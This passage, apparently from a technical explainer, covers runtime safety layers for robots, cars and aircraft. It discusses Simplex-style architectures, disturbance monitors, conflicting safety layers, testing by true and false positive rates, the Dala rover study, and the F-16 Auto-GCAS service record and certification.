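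| Design | Chance of an accident when both functions fail | With $f_1 = 0.1$, $f_2 = 0.9$, $f_3 = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | $f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2$ | 91% |
| Perception Simplex | $f_1$ | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | $f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$ | 51% |

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but in this invented case it is five times that of Perception Simplex. It is small only if lane errors rarely mislead the layer or rarely coincide with missed obstacles. The graph test does not establish that they rarely coincide, because two functions can pass it while sharing cameras. TransFuser++, the driving network in the experiments, computes both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so low sun might cause errors in both.

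To test the design in the CARLA driving simulator, the researchers recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present to simulate the network missing it. Each design drove ten times in each scenario, and a run ended if the car stopped completely.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane | Average time of completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
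| Network alone | Collided every time | Completed 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped every time | Completed 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | Stopped every time | Completed 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The lane information removed most of the needless stops. In the other three runs the car still braked, because lane detection placed the obstacle slightly inside the car's lane. Completed runs took 44% longer than with the network alone, which had driven faster than the provably safe speed.

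TransFuser++ cannot accept instructions about obstacles, so the researchers tested the other link in a second simulator, nuPlan, with a different planner. When the planner missed an obstacle in its lane, the car still completed the route in 29 of 39 runs, because the planner changed lanes before braking became necessary. They report no runs of that planner without the link, so it is unclear how much the link contributed. The two links have never run together in one car, and the CARLA tests took place in clear daylight with no traffic.

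All of this assumes a working lidar. Mud on the sensor would affect both the network and the geometric detector. A check that enough valid readings remain, like the one on the Ratler's laser, could at least detect the failure and stop the robot.

### Damage that makes the model wrong

Damage to the machine makes the safety controller's model inaccurate, even if the sensors are still accurate. For example, a cart with a damaged wheel has more friction, so the same force moves it less than the model predicts. The safety controller may then take over at the usual boundary and fail to keep the machine inside it.

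RSimplex detects this by comparing the machine's motion with the motion its model predicts. If the brakes should slow a robot by 2 m/s² and it slows by only 1.4, the missing 0.6 is the disturbance. In general,

$$\sigma = \dot x - Ax - Bu,$$

where $Ax + Bu$ is the predicted rate of change under the command $u$. Computing $\dot x$ directly from noisy measurements would amplify the noise, so the monitor calculates a smoothed version of $\sigma$ without it. Wang and colleagues prove that the result does not depend on which commands the planner sends. Even random commands cause no false alarm, so engineers can tell damage from a software fault.

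The safety controller takes over when the disturbance is larger than an undamaged machine could produce, or when the state is about to leave the safe set. It then subtracts the estimated disturbance from its command. The cancellation is imperfect, but it keeps the machine within a known distance $\varepsilon$ of the path an undisturbed machine would follow.

The researchers tested this on a simulated aircraft's pitching motion. In 5,000 runs with different starting states and failure times, they tripled the size of the disturbance and made it faster. The monitor detected the change within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of the runs. It missed a disturbance that oscillated at 150 Hz because the smoothing removed it. The boundary check still protects the aircraft in such a case, but the aircraft takes much longer to settle. In another run, a software fault produced random commands from 0.25 seconds onwards.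 The safety controller took over at 0.56 seconds and kept the aircraft within its limits through two later physical failures.

The designer has to know in advance how large a disturbance the damage could cause. The proof also excludes failed sensors and actuators, so it does not cover a seized brake or a jammed elevator. These results come only from simulation.

### What a disturbance costs

A designer who wants protection against a bounded disturbance has to calculate the safe set for the worst case. For the robot driving at a wall, suppose that the distance measurement may be wrong by $e$ and that a slope or a gust may push the robot forwards with an acceleration of up to $w$. The safe states are then those with

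$$d - e - v\tau - \frac{v^2}{2(a - w)} \ge 0.$$

A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² without delay needs 2.25 m to stop from 3 m/s. An error of 10 cm and a push of 0.5 m/s² increase that to 3.1 m. The push alone removes 13% of the safe combinations of distance and speed.

RSimplex applies the same reasoning to an ellipsoid. It starts from the set that the safety controller can hold without disturbances and shrinks it until every remaining state is at least $\varepsilon$ from the old boundary. Wang and colleagues don't state the loss, but it follows from the geometry. The fraction of the set that remains is

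$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{r}\right)^n,$$

where $r$ is the ellipsoid's shortest half-width and $n$ is the number of state variables.

| State variables | Set remaining if $\varepsilon$ is 10% of $r$ | Set remaining if $\varepsilon$ is 20% of $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 64% |
| 4 | 66% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 11% |

If $\varepsilon$ reaches $r$, no states remain, however long the ellipsoid is in other directions. Stronger control can reduce $\varepsilon$, but it can also flatten the ellipsoid, which reduces $r$. Wang and colleagues recover some of the lost states by preparing three safety controllers and accepting any state that at least one of them can handle.

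### A limit that moves during operation

Sometimes the machine is undamaged but the forbidden region grows. Suppose a cart is heading for a position 5 m along a track when someone closes a gate at 3 m. The Simplex layer still keeps the cart inside its original safe set, but part of that set now lies beyond the gate.

Redesigning the safety controller and recalculating its safe set on the spot usually takes too long. *Emergency-Brake Simplex* (Shen and Wang, 2025) keeps the existing controller and changes the target state it steers towards. For a linear machine, the controller keeps the state inside an ellipsoid centred on the target, with the current state on its edge. Moving the target closer to the current state therefore shrinks the ellipsoid without requiring a new controller design.

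Suppose a gate at 3 m closes when the cart is at 2 m and its target is at 5 m. We scale the cart's speed so that the ellipsoid is a circle in a plot of position against speed. At a scaled speed of 0.3, the circle around the old target extends to about 8 m. Moving the target to 2 m shrinks the radius to 0.3, so the cart cannot pass 2.3 m. At a scaled speed of 1.2, a circle around 2 m would extend to 3.2 m and cross the gate. Moving the target back to 1.78 m gives a circle that just touches the gate.

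The algorithm first uses a formula to find the permitted target nearest to the current state, then checks whether the resulting ellipsoid stays within the new limits. If it doesn't, the algorithm runs a slower numerical search.

In Shen and Wang's simulations, the formula was about 10,000 times faster than redesigning the controller, and the numerical search was about 100 times faster. With a time limit of 1.5 seconds, their method succeeded in 49.44% of cases and redesign in none. They report that without the limit, their method improved the success rate by 40.81% over redesign, but they do not make clear whether this is a relative gain or percentage points.

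The method failed in about half the cases, so a machine that relies on it needs a fallback. It also interrupts the task, because the new target is near the machine's current state rather than where the planner was sending it. It handles only machines with linear dynamics and linear constraints, and it doesn't work if the machine is already inside the new forbidden region.

### A crash that stops both controllers

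Separate memory spaces and a higher priority for the safety controller do not help if both controllers run under one operating system and it freezes. Neither can then send a command, and some motor controllers keep carrying out the last one they received.

Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009), in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, point out that even formally verified protection within an application does not protect the machine from errors in the operating system and the processor. Their System-Level Simplex puts the safety components on a separate circuit, whose hardware description their tools generate. If the main processor crashes or sends its command late, the circuit can use its own command instead.

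Bak and colleagues applied the design to an inverted pendulum and a cardiac pacemaker and injected faults into both. Neither machine can simply shut down. But *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* notes that the backup doesn't have to do everything the main system did, because a reduced function may be enough for safety. A pacemaker, for instance, might fall back on a fixed rhythm.

The remedy requires a second device, and the safety controller has to be simple enough to run on it. It also doesn't protect against failures in parts that the two devices share. Suppose the main computer hangs once in 100 hours and takes a minute to restart, while the safety circuit fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the circuit will fail during a restart about once in 600 million hours. If both depend on a sensor cable that breaks once in a million hours, the cable will disable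 them together 600 times as often.

Isolating the safety software from the neural network with a hypervisor costs less than using separate computers, because both run on one chip. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* takes this approach for its pendulum and rover because separate computers add size, weight and power consumption. The hypervisor reserves parts of the cache and memory bandwidth for each virtual machine, so heavy computation in the neural network slows the safety software less.

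More than 99% of 10,000 test messages between the rover's two virtual machines made the round trip in 10 microseconds or less. But both machines depend on the same chip, power supply and hypervisor. Only the safety virtual machine can command the motors, and it runs a version of Linux. If that Linux freezes, neither controller can reach the brakes. System-Level Simplex addresses this kind of failure.

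### No safe fallback, or two that conflict

All these remedies need a fallback that works. An aircraft can rely on a holding circle only while its engine runs, because without power it loses altitude as it circles and no state in the air stays safe indefinitely. The safety layer can still guarantee a landing by forcing a turn toward the last reachable runway before that runway goes out of range. From 1,500 m above the ground, an aircraft that glides 12 m for every metre it descends can travel 18 km in still air, minus the distance it loses in turns.

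If no runway is in range, the safe set is empty. A strict safety filter then has no solution, but a designer can let the filter break its condition at a price:

$$\min_{u,\,\delta} \; \|u - u_{des}\|^2 + p\,\delta^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x) - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ measures the violation and $p$ sets how heavily the filter penalizes it. If $\delta$ has no upper limit, this filter always finds a command, but it no longer guarantees safety. It may even allow a small violation when a fully safe command exists, so the designer should use it only after the strict filter has failed.

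Two safety layers that each work correctly alone can also be dangerous when combined. Suppose a tall robot has one layer to prevent collisions and another to prevent tipping. The collision layer is designed for braking at 2 m/s², so it lets the robot approach a wall at 3 m/s until it is 2.25 m away. The tipping layer limits braking to 1 m/s², so the robot needs 4.5 m to stop and hits the wall at 2.1 m/s. If the collision layer overrides the tipping layer instead, the robot may fall over.

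The remedy is to calculate one safe set for both rules, using a single controller that can satisfy them together. In this case a robot moving at 3 m/s has to start braking 4.5 m from the wall, twice as far away. The states that both layers accept are not necessarily safe, because each layer may rely on a recovery that the other forbids.

Designers can't always calculate a joint set, because different organisations may control the two layers. In July 2002, two airliners were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. The on-board collision-avoidance systems directed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the air traffic controller told the first crew to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. In response, aviation authorities clarified that crews must follow the on-board system when its instruction conflicts with the controller's.

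## Testing a safety layer and reading its service record

Before anyone relies on a safety layer, engineers have to test it on both dangerous and harmless commands from the planner.

### Four outcomes for each command

Under any one rule, a command is either safe or dangerous, and the layer either lets it through or intervenes. Testers call an intervention a "positive", as doctors call a test result positive when it detects a disease.

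| | Layer lets the command through | Layer intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe command | Rightly passed (true negative) | Wrongly stopped (false positive) |
| Dangerous command | Wrongly passed (false negative) | Rightly stopped (true positive) |

A wrong stop is a needless intervention. Two rates summarise the outcomes:

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}.$$

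A test of a safety layer measures the share of dangerous commands it stops and the share of safe commands it stops. Suppose a planner issues 10,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous, and engineers try three layers beneath it.

| Layer | Dangerous commands stopped | Safe commands stopped | Commands judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops everything | 100 of 100 | 9,900 of 9,900 | 1% |
| Passes everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 99% |
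| Selective | 98 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 99% |

A layer that stops everything has a perfect true positive rate, but the robot never moves. Accuracy, the share of correct judgements, is also inadequate on its own because it can give a useful layer the same score as one that does nothing. A tester therefore needs both the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

What these rates mean in practice also depends on how often commands are dangerous. About half of the selective layer's 197 interventions are needless. If only one command in 10,000 were dangerous, the same layer would make about 100 needless interventions for every useful one. A good planner issues fewer dangerous commands than a bad one, so the layer beneath it needs a far lower false positive rate.

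### Mistimed requests on a simulated rover

Powell and colleagues measured these outcomes for the functional layer of Dala, the LAAS rover, which has 21 rules about when its services may run. They wrote a valid script for a typical mission, in which the rover drives to set places, takes photographs and communicates with an orbiter. They used a partly automated procedure to alter the script at random by deleting a request, inserting an extra one or swapping two. The executive, OpenPRS, rejected seven of the 300 altered scripts as plainly faulty, and the team ran the other 293 on each of three versions of the layer.

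The first version was the ordinary GenoM software, which enforces only two of the four families of rules. The other two versions came from the formal BIP model, an early one and a later one that the team corrected after testing the early one. All three drove a simulated robot, partly because a real one might have behaved dangerously under the altered scripts. The researchers ignored whether the rover completed its mission, since an altered script may no longer describe a sensible mission.

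Software logged every request and reply that crossed the layer's interface. For each type of rule the researchers then wrote an oracle, a program that reads the log and decides whether the layer handled each request correctly. Take the rule that the rover may drive only after a service has set its speed. The oracle looks for a successful reply from that service before the request to drive, and classifies the request as follows:

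- If the speed was set and the drive ran, the layer rightly passed the request.
- If the speed was set and the layer rejected the drive under this rule, it wrongly stopped it.
- If the speed was not set, a drive that ran is a wrong pass and a rejection under this rule is a right stop.

The oracle checks the error message as well as whether the request was rejected. Otherwise, a layer that rejected every request to drive would satisfy the rule. The oracle puts rejections under other rules in a separate category and gives no verdict on requests that never receive a reply.

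Running the 293 scripts took about 25 hours, and analysing the logs took about 30 minutes. Because the analysis is separate from the runs, the team could add or correct a rule without running the robot again.

| | GenoM | First BIP version | Corrected BIP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the layer hung | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| Runs with at least one wrong pass | 74 | 40 | 11 |
| Runs with at least one wrong stop | 5 | 0 | 0 |
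| Runs with none of these | 74.1% | 72.7% | 95.9% |
| Dangerous requests wrongly passed | 6.9% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Safe requests wrongly stopped | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

The first BIP version let fewer dangerous requests through than GenoM but hung in one run out of seven. Hangs barely affect the two rates, because a request without a reply gets no verdict. On a real rover, the wheels might keep turning if the layer froze.

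GenoM stopped none of the dangerous requests under the two families of rules that it does not enforce. Its overall figure of 6.9% looks respectable only because about 93% of the dangerous requests in these scripts fell under the other two families. A different mix of alterations would have produced a different figure, so testers should report the rate for each rule.

The tests uncovered three defects. The first BIP version never enforced the rules that require one set of activities to finish before another starts, because someone had accidentally left the connector out of the model. Proving the model free of deadlock would not reveal such an omission. The single hang in the corrected version came from a fault in the code generator, so the running program did not match the model that the team had proved correct.

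The third defect was in GenoM's documentation. Five GenoM runs with wrong stops led the researchers to discover that any initialisation request interrupts every activity. They had written their oracle from the manual, which did not mention this feature. If the oracle treated it as a rule, GenoM's wrong stops would disappear and the BIP versions would score worse, because their developers had not known about it either.

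The 11 runs with wrong passes in the corrected version were probably errors in the verdicts. If a drive ends inside the layer just before a stop request arrives, but the report of its end reaches the log a few milliseconds late, the log shows the stop request first and the layer appears not to have interrupted the drive. Powell and colleagues examined each case by hand and found a plausible explanation of this kind. They point out that the same delay can make a real wrong pass look correct, and nobody would investigate it. They suggest marking verdicts on nearly simultaneous events as suspicious.

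The 95.9% may also be too favourable because the team corrected the BIP version after seeing its results on these scripts, then retested it on the same ones. A fresh set of altered scripts would have been a fairer test. All the scripts came from one mission, and the alterations changed only the order and presence of requests, not their parameters. The study is strong evidence that random mistimed requests find defects that proofs and documentation miss, but weaker evidence about how often the layer would fail on a real mission.

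### The F-16's record

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which recovered the unconscious student pilot over Arizona in May 2016, has one of the longest public service records of any safety layer. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft's voice warning called "altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000, but the pilot could not respond to either. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* adds that he regained consciousness during the automatic recovery and pulled harder himself.

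The US Air Force began fitting its automatic ground collision avoidance system in September 2014. Within four months it had saved two pilots, the first of them in a steep strafing attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The official tally in Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, gives a later count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli branch said the system had saved at least that many when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

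Recording a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have hit the ground. That judgement is usually sound, because the system waits until the last moment, but a pilot can sometimes recover without the system. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese F-16 without the system whose pilot lost consciousness in December 2025. The aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before calls from another pilot woke him, and he landed safely.

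The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of the accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. That figure is an estimate of how the system would have performed in past accidents, and the system's service record is too short to confirm it. If the system had prevented a crash in all of 12 such emergencies, its true success rate could still be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. Confirming 98% would take 149 emergencies without a crash. The published tallies also count only successes, so they don't show how many equipped aircraft hit the ground.

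The system was not designed to prevent collisions between aircraft, which made up about 24% of F-16 losses according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's 2021 release *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. By then the laboratory had flight-tested a combined system for ground and mid-air collisions, but the Air Force lacked a suitable data link for aircraft to exchange their positions.

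Other aircraft lack the system, including an F-16V that Taiwan lost during a night flight in January 2026. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that the aircraft's analogue flight controls make the system hard to install. The pilot had reported a mission computer fault that kept him from seeing his altitude or flight path. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that the ground-collision system takes data from the same computer, so it would not have worked even if installed.

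### Why avoiding the ground comes third

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the system's design principles in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Preventing crashes comes last because almost every minute of flying is safe, so a system that sometimes endangers a healthy aircraft could easily cause more crashes than it prevents. The second principle, not interrupting pilots, matters because they can switch the system off. Suppose one design prevents 98% of crashes while it is on, and pilots leave it on for 99% of their flying. Another prevents 99.9% while it is on, but it interrupts pilots so often that they leave it on for only 80%. If emergencies are equally likely with the system on or off, the first design prevents 97% of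 all crashes and the second only 80%.

The designers therefore had to find out when a recovery starts to feel unnecessary. Earlier efforts had used height above the ground, but this team used time. Test pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and then rated their anxiety. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

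The "nuisance budget" is the time between the moment when a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last moment when a full-strength recovery would still clear the ground. Suppose the budget were 1.5 seconds. An aircraft descending at 200 m/s would lose 300 m in that time, and one descending at 50 m/s would lose 75 m. A fixed height margin of 300 m would suit the first aircraft but interrupt the second about six seconds before a crash became unavoidable.

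Errors in the terrain data, the aircraft's position and the predicted manoeuvre all have to fit within this budget. If they do not, the system must either start the recovery early and annoy pilots or start it on time and risk hitting the ground. The recovery, a roll to wings-level followed by a 5 g pull, also has to be aggressive because a gentle one would need to begin earlier.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots who had previously answered a survey. The strongest influence on their trust was that the system avoided false alarms. They also trusted it because they had seen it work and because the manoeuvre matched their training. Two arrows on the head-up display move together as a recovery approaches, which helped the pilots anticipate it.

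Interviews with 15 test pilots cannot show how the average squadron pilot feels about the technology. One of the researchers, Mark Skoog of NASA, had also worked to get it adopted, though he had reason to know how pilots felt. *Automation saves another pilot*, published by AOPA, a US association of aircraft owners and pilots, cites him as saying that fighter pilots once resisted it.

Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that those who believe it will always save them may fly more aggressively, and that the arrows could help them fly closer to the ground. A rising number of saves might then reflect riskier flying as well as a better system.

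### What certification asks for

The Air Force approves its own aircraft, but a civil aircraft with a similar system would have to satisfy the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which considers the worst consequence a failure could have. FAA VAIL Project's *Airplane Certification and its Effects on Digital Safety System Design* explains that any system whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet the strictest development standard, Design Assurance Level A. A layer that can take over the flight controls would probably be in that category.

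The FAA also holds the pilot in command responsible for the aircraft's safety, but a useful safety layer cannot wait for the pilot's permission. A disoriented pilot may refuse a recovery because of the disorientation that caused the danger, and asking a busy pilot for permission adds to their workload.

To limit the cost of Level A, the project gives each safety system one function. Checking effort grows exponentially with complexity, so a system that avoids only the ground is much easier to approve than one that also avoids aircraft and storms. If two functions each depend on ten yes-or-no conditions, there are 2,048 combinations to check when they are separate systems and more than a million when they are combined.

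The saving exists only while the functions stay separate. Both move the same control surfaces, so someone still has to decide what happens when the ground layer commands a climb and the traffic layer commands a descent. The combined ground and mid-air system is an attempt to resolve that conflict within one design.

ASTM International's standard practice F3269 covers runtime assurance of aircraft. The 2017 edition addressed unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to other aircraft systems. Like Simplex, it puts a monitor, a switch and a recovery function around a complex function that engineers cannot fully verify. Those three parts and the data they rely on need the level of evidence that the hazard requires, while the complex function can have less. Following the practice does not by itself certify an aircraft, because the regulator decides whether to accept it.

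Service experience cannot replace this evidence. Suppose 600 F-16s each flew 200 hours a year for ten years, or 1.2 million hours, and the system never endangered one of them. That record would support, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 2.5 dangerous failures per million hours. The civil limit of one per billion hours is 2,500 times stricter.

Flight tests have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 flights in trials that ended in 2010. Even if each recovery were independent, the chance of failure could still be nearly one in 500. But recoveries on the same flight share an aircraft, a pilot and the weather, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 1,670 independent recoveries would provide.

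A proof can cover rare cases that flight testing would never reach, because it applies to every state in the model. But it depends on the model being right and the code matching it, and the Dala tests found a failure of each kind. Engineers therefore need a proof to support the one-in-a-billion claim and tests to check that the proof applies to the software on board.

A service record covers conditions that neither the modellers nor the testers thought of, but it applies only to one version of the software on one kind of aircraft. The F-16 system is still changing, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), and the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Twelve saves on F-16s are encouraging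 for Navy pilots, but their aircraft are heavier and have different engines, so they need their own recovery calculations and tests.

### Measuring what a layer costs

The usual measure of a layer's interference is how far it moves the planner's commands. Hobbs and colleagues suggest the size of the difference between $u_{des}$ and $u_{act}$, or its total over time. The choice affects how layers compare. Suppose a planner asks a robot to drive at 1 m/s for 100 seconds. One layer trims 5% off the speed throughout, and another stops the robot once for five seconds. The total difference is 5 m for both, but the largest difference at any moment is 0.05 m/s for the first layer and 1 m/s for the second.

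| Measure | Trims the speed throughout | Stops once |
|---|---|---|
| Share of commands changed | 100% | 5% |
| Total deviation (distance lost) | 5 m | 5 m |
| Total squared deviation | 0.25 m²/s | 5 m²/s |
| Largest correction | 0.05 m/s | 1 m/s |

Both robots cover 95 m. The first layer looks 20 times worse than the second if a tester counts changed commands, and 20 times better if the tester squares the deviation, which penalises large corrections. The designer should choose the measure before seeing the results and base it on the job, since a sudden stop matters more when a robot carries soup than when it carries boxes.

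None of these measures separates needless interventions from useful ones, because that requires knowing what would have happened without the layer. In simulation, the tester can run the same scenario from the same starting point with and without the layer. If the robot breaks no rule without the layer, the interventions were probably needless. A simpler test uses a planner known to issue only safe commands, so that every intervention counts as needless.

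Engineers who have calculated the largest safe set can also compare the layer with it. Three metres from the wall, the filter with $\alpha = 1$ in the earlier example allowed a steady speed of 2.0 m/s, while the Simplex switch allowed 3.3 m/s. The filter's corrections between those speeds are needless if the model is exact. But the same caution protected the robot when its brakes were half as strong as the designer had assumed, so a tester should repeat the comparison with errors in the model before treating the lower speed as unnecessary.

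On a real machine with a human in control, nobody can rerun the flight without the layer to see whether an intervention was needed. Operators can judge each intervention afterwards, as the test pilots did when they rated their own recoveries, and the log can record how many hours the layer was switched off. Evaluators should count needless interventions per hour of operation. If a layer checks ten commands a second and wrongly stops one in 10,000, its false positive rate is 0.01%, but it interrupts the operator 3.6 times an hour.
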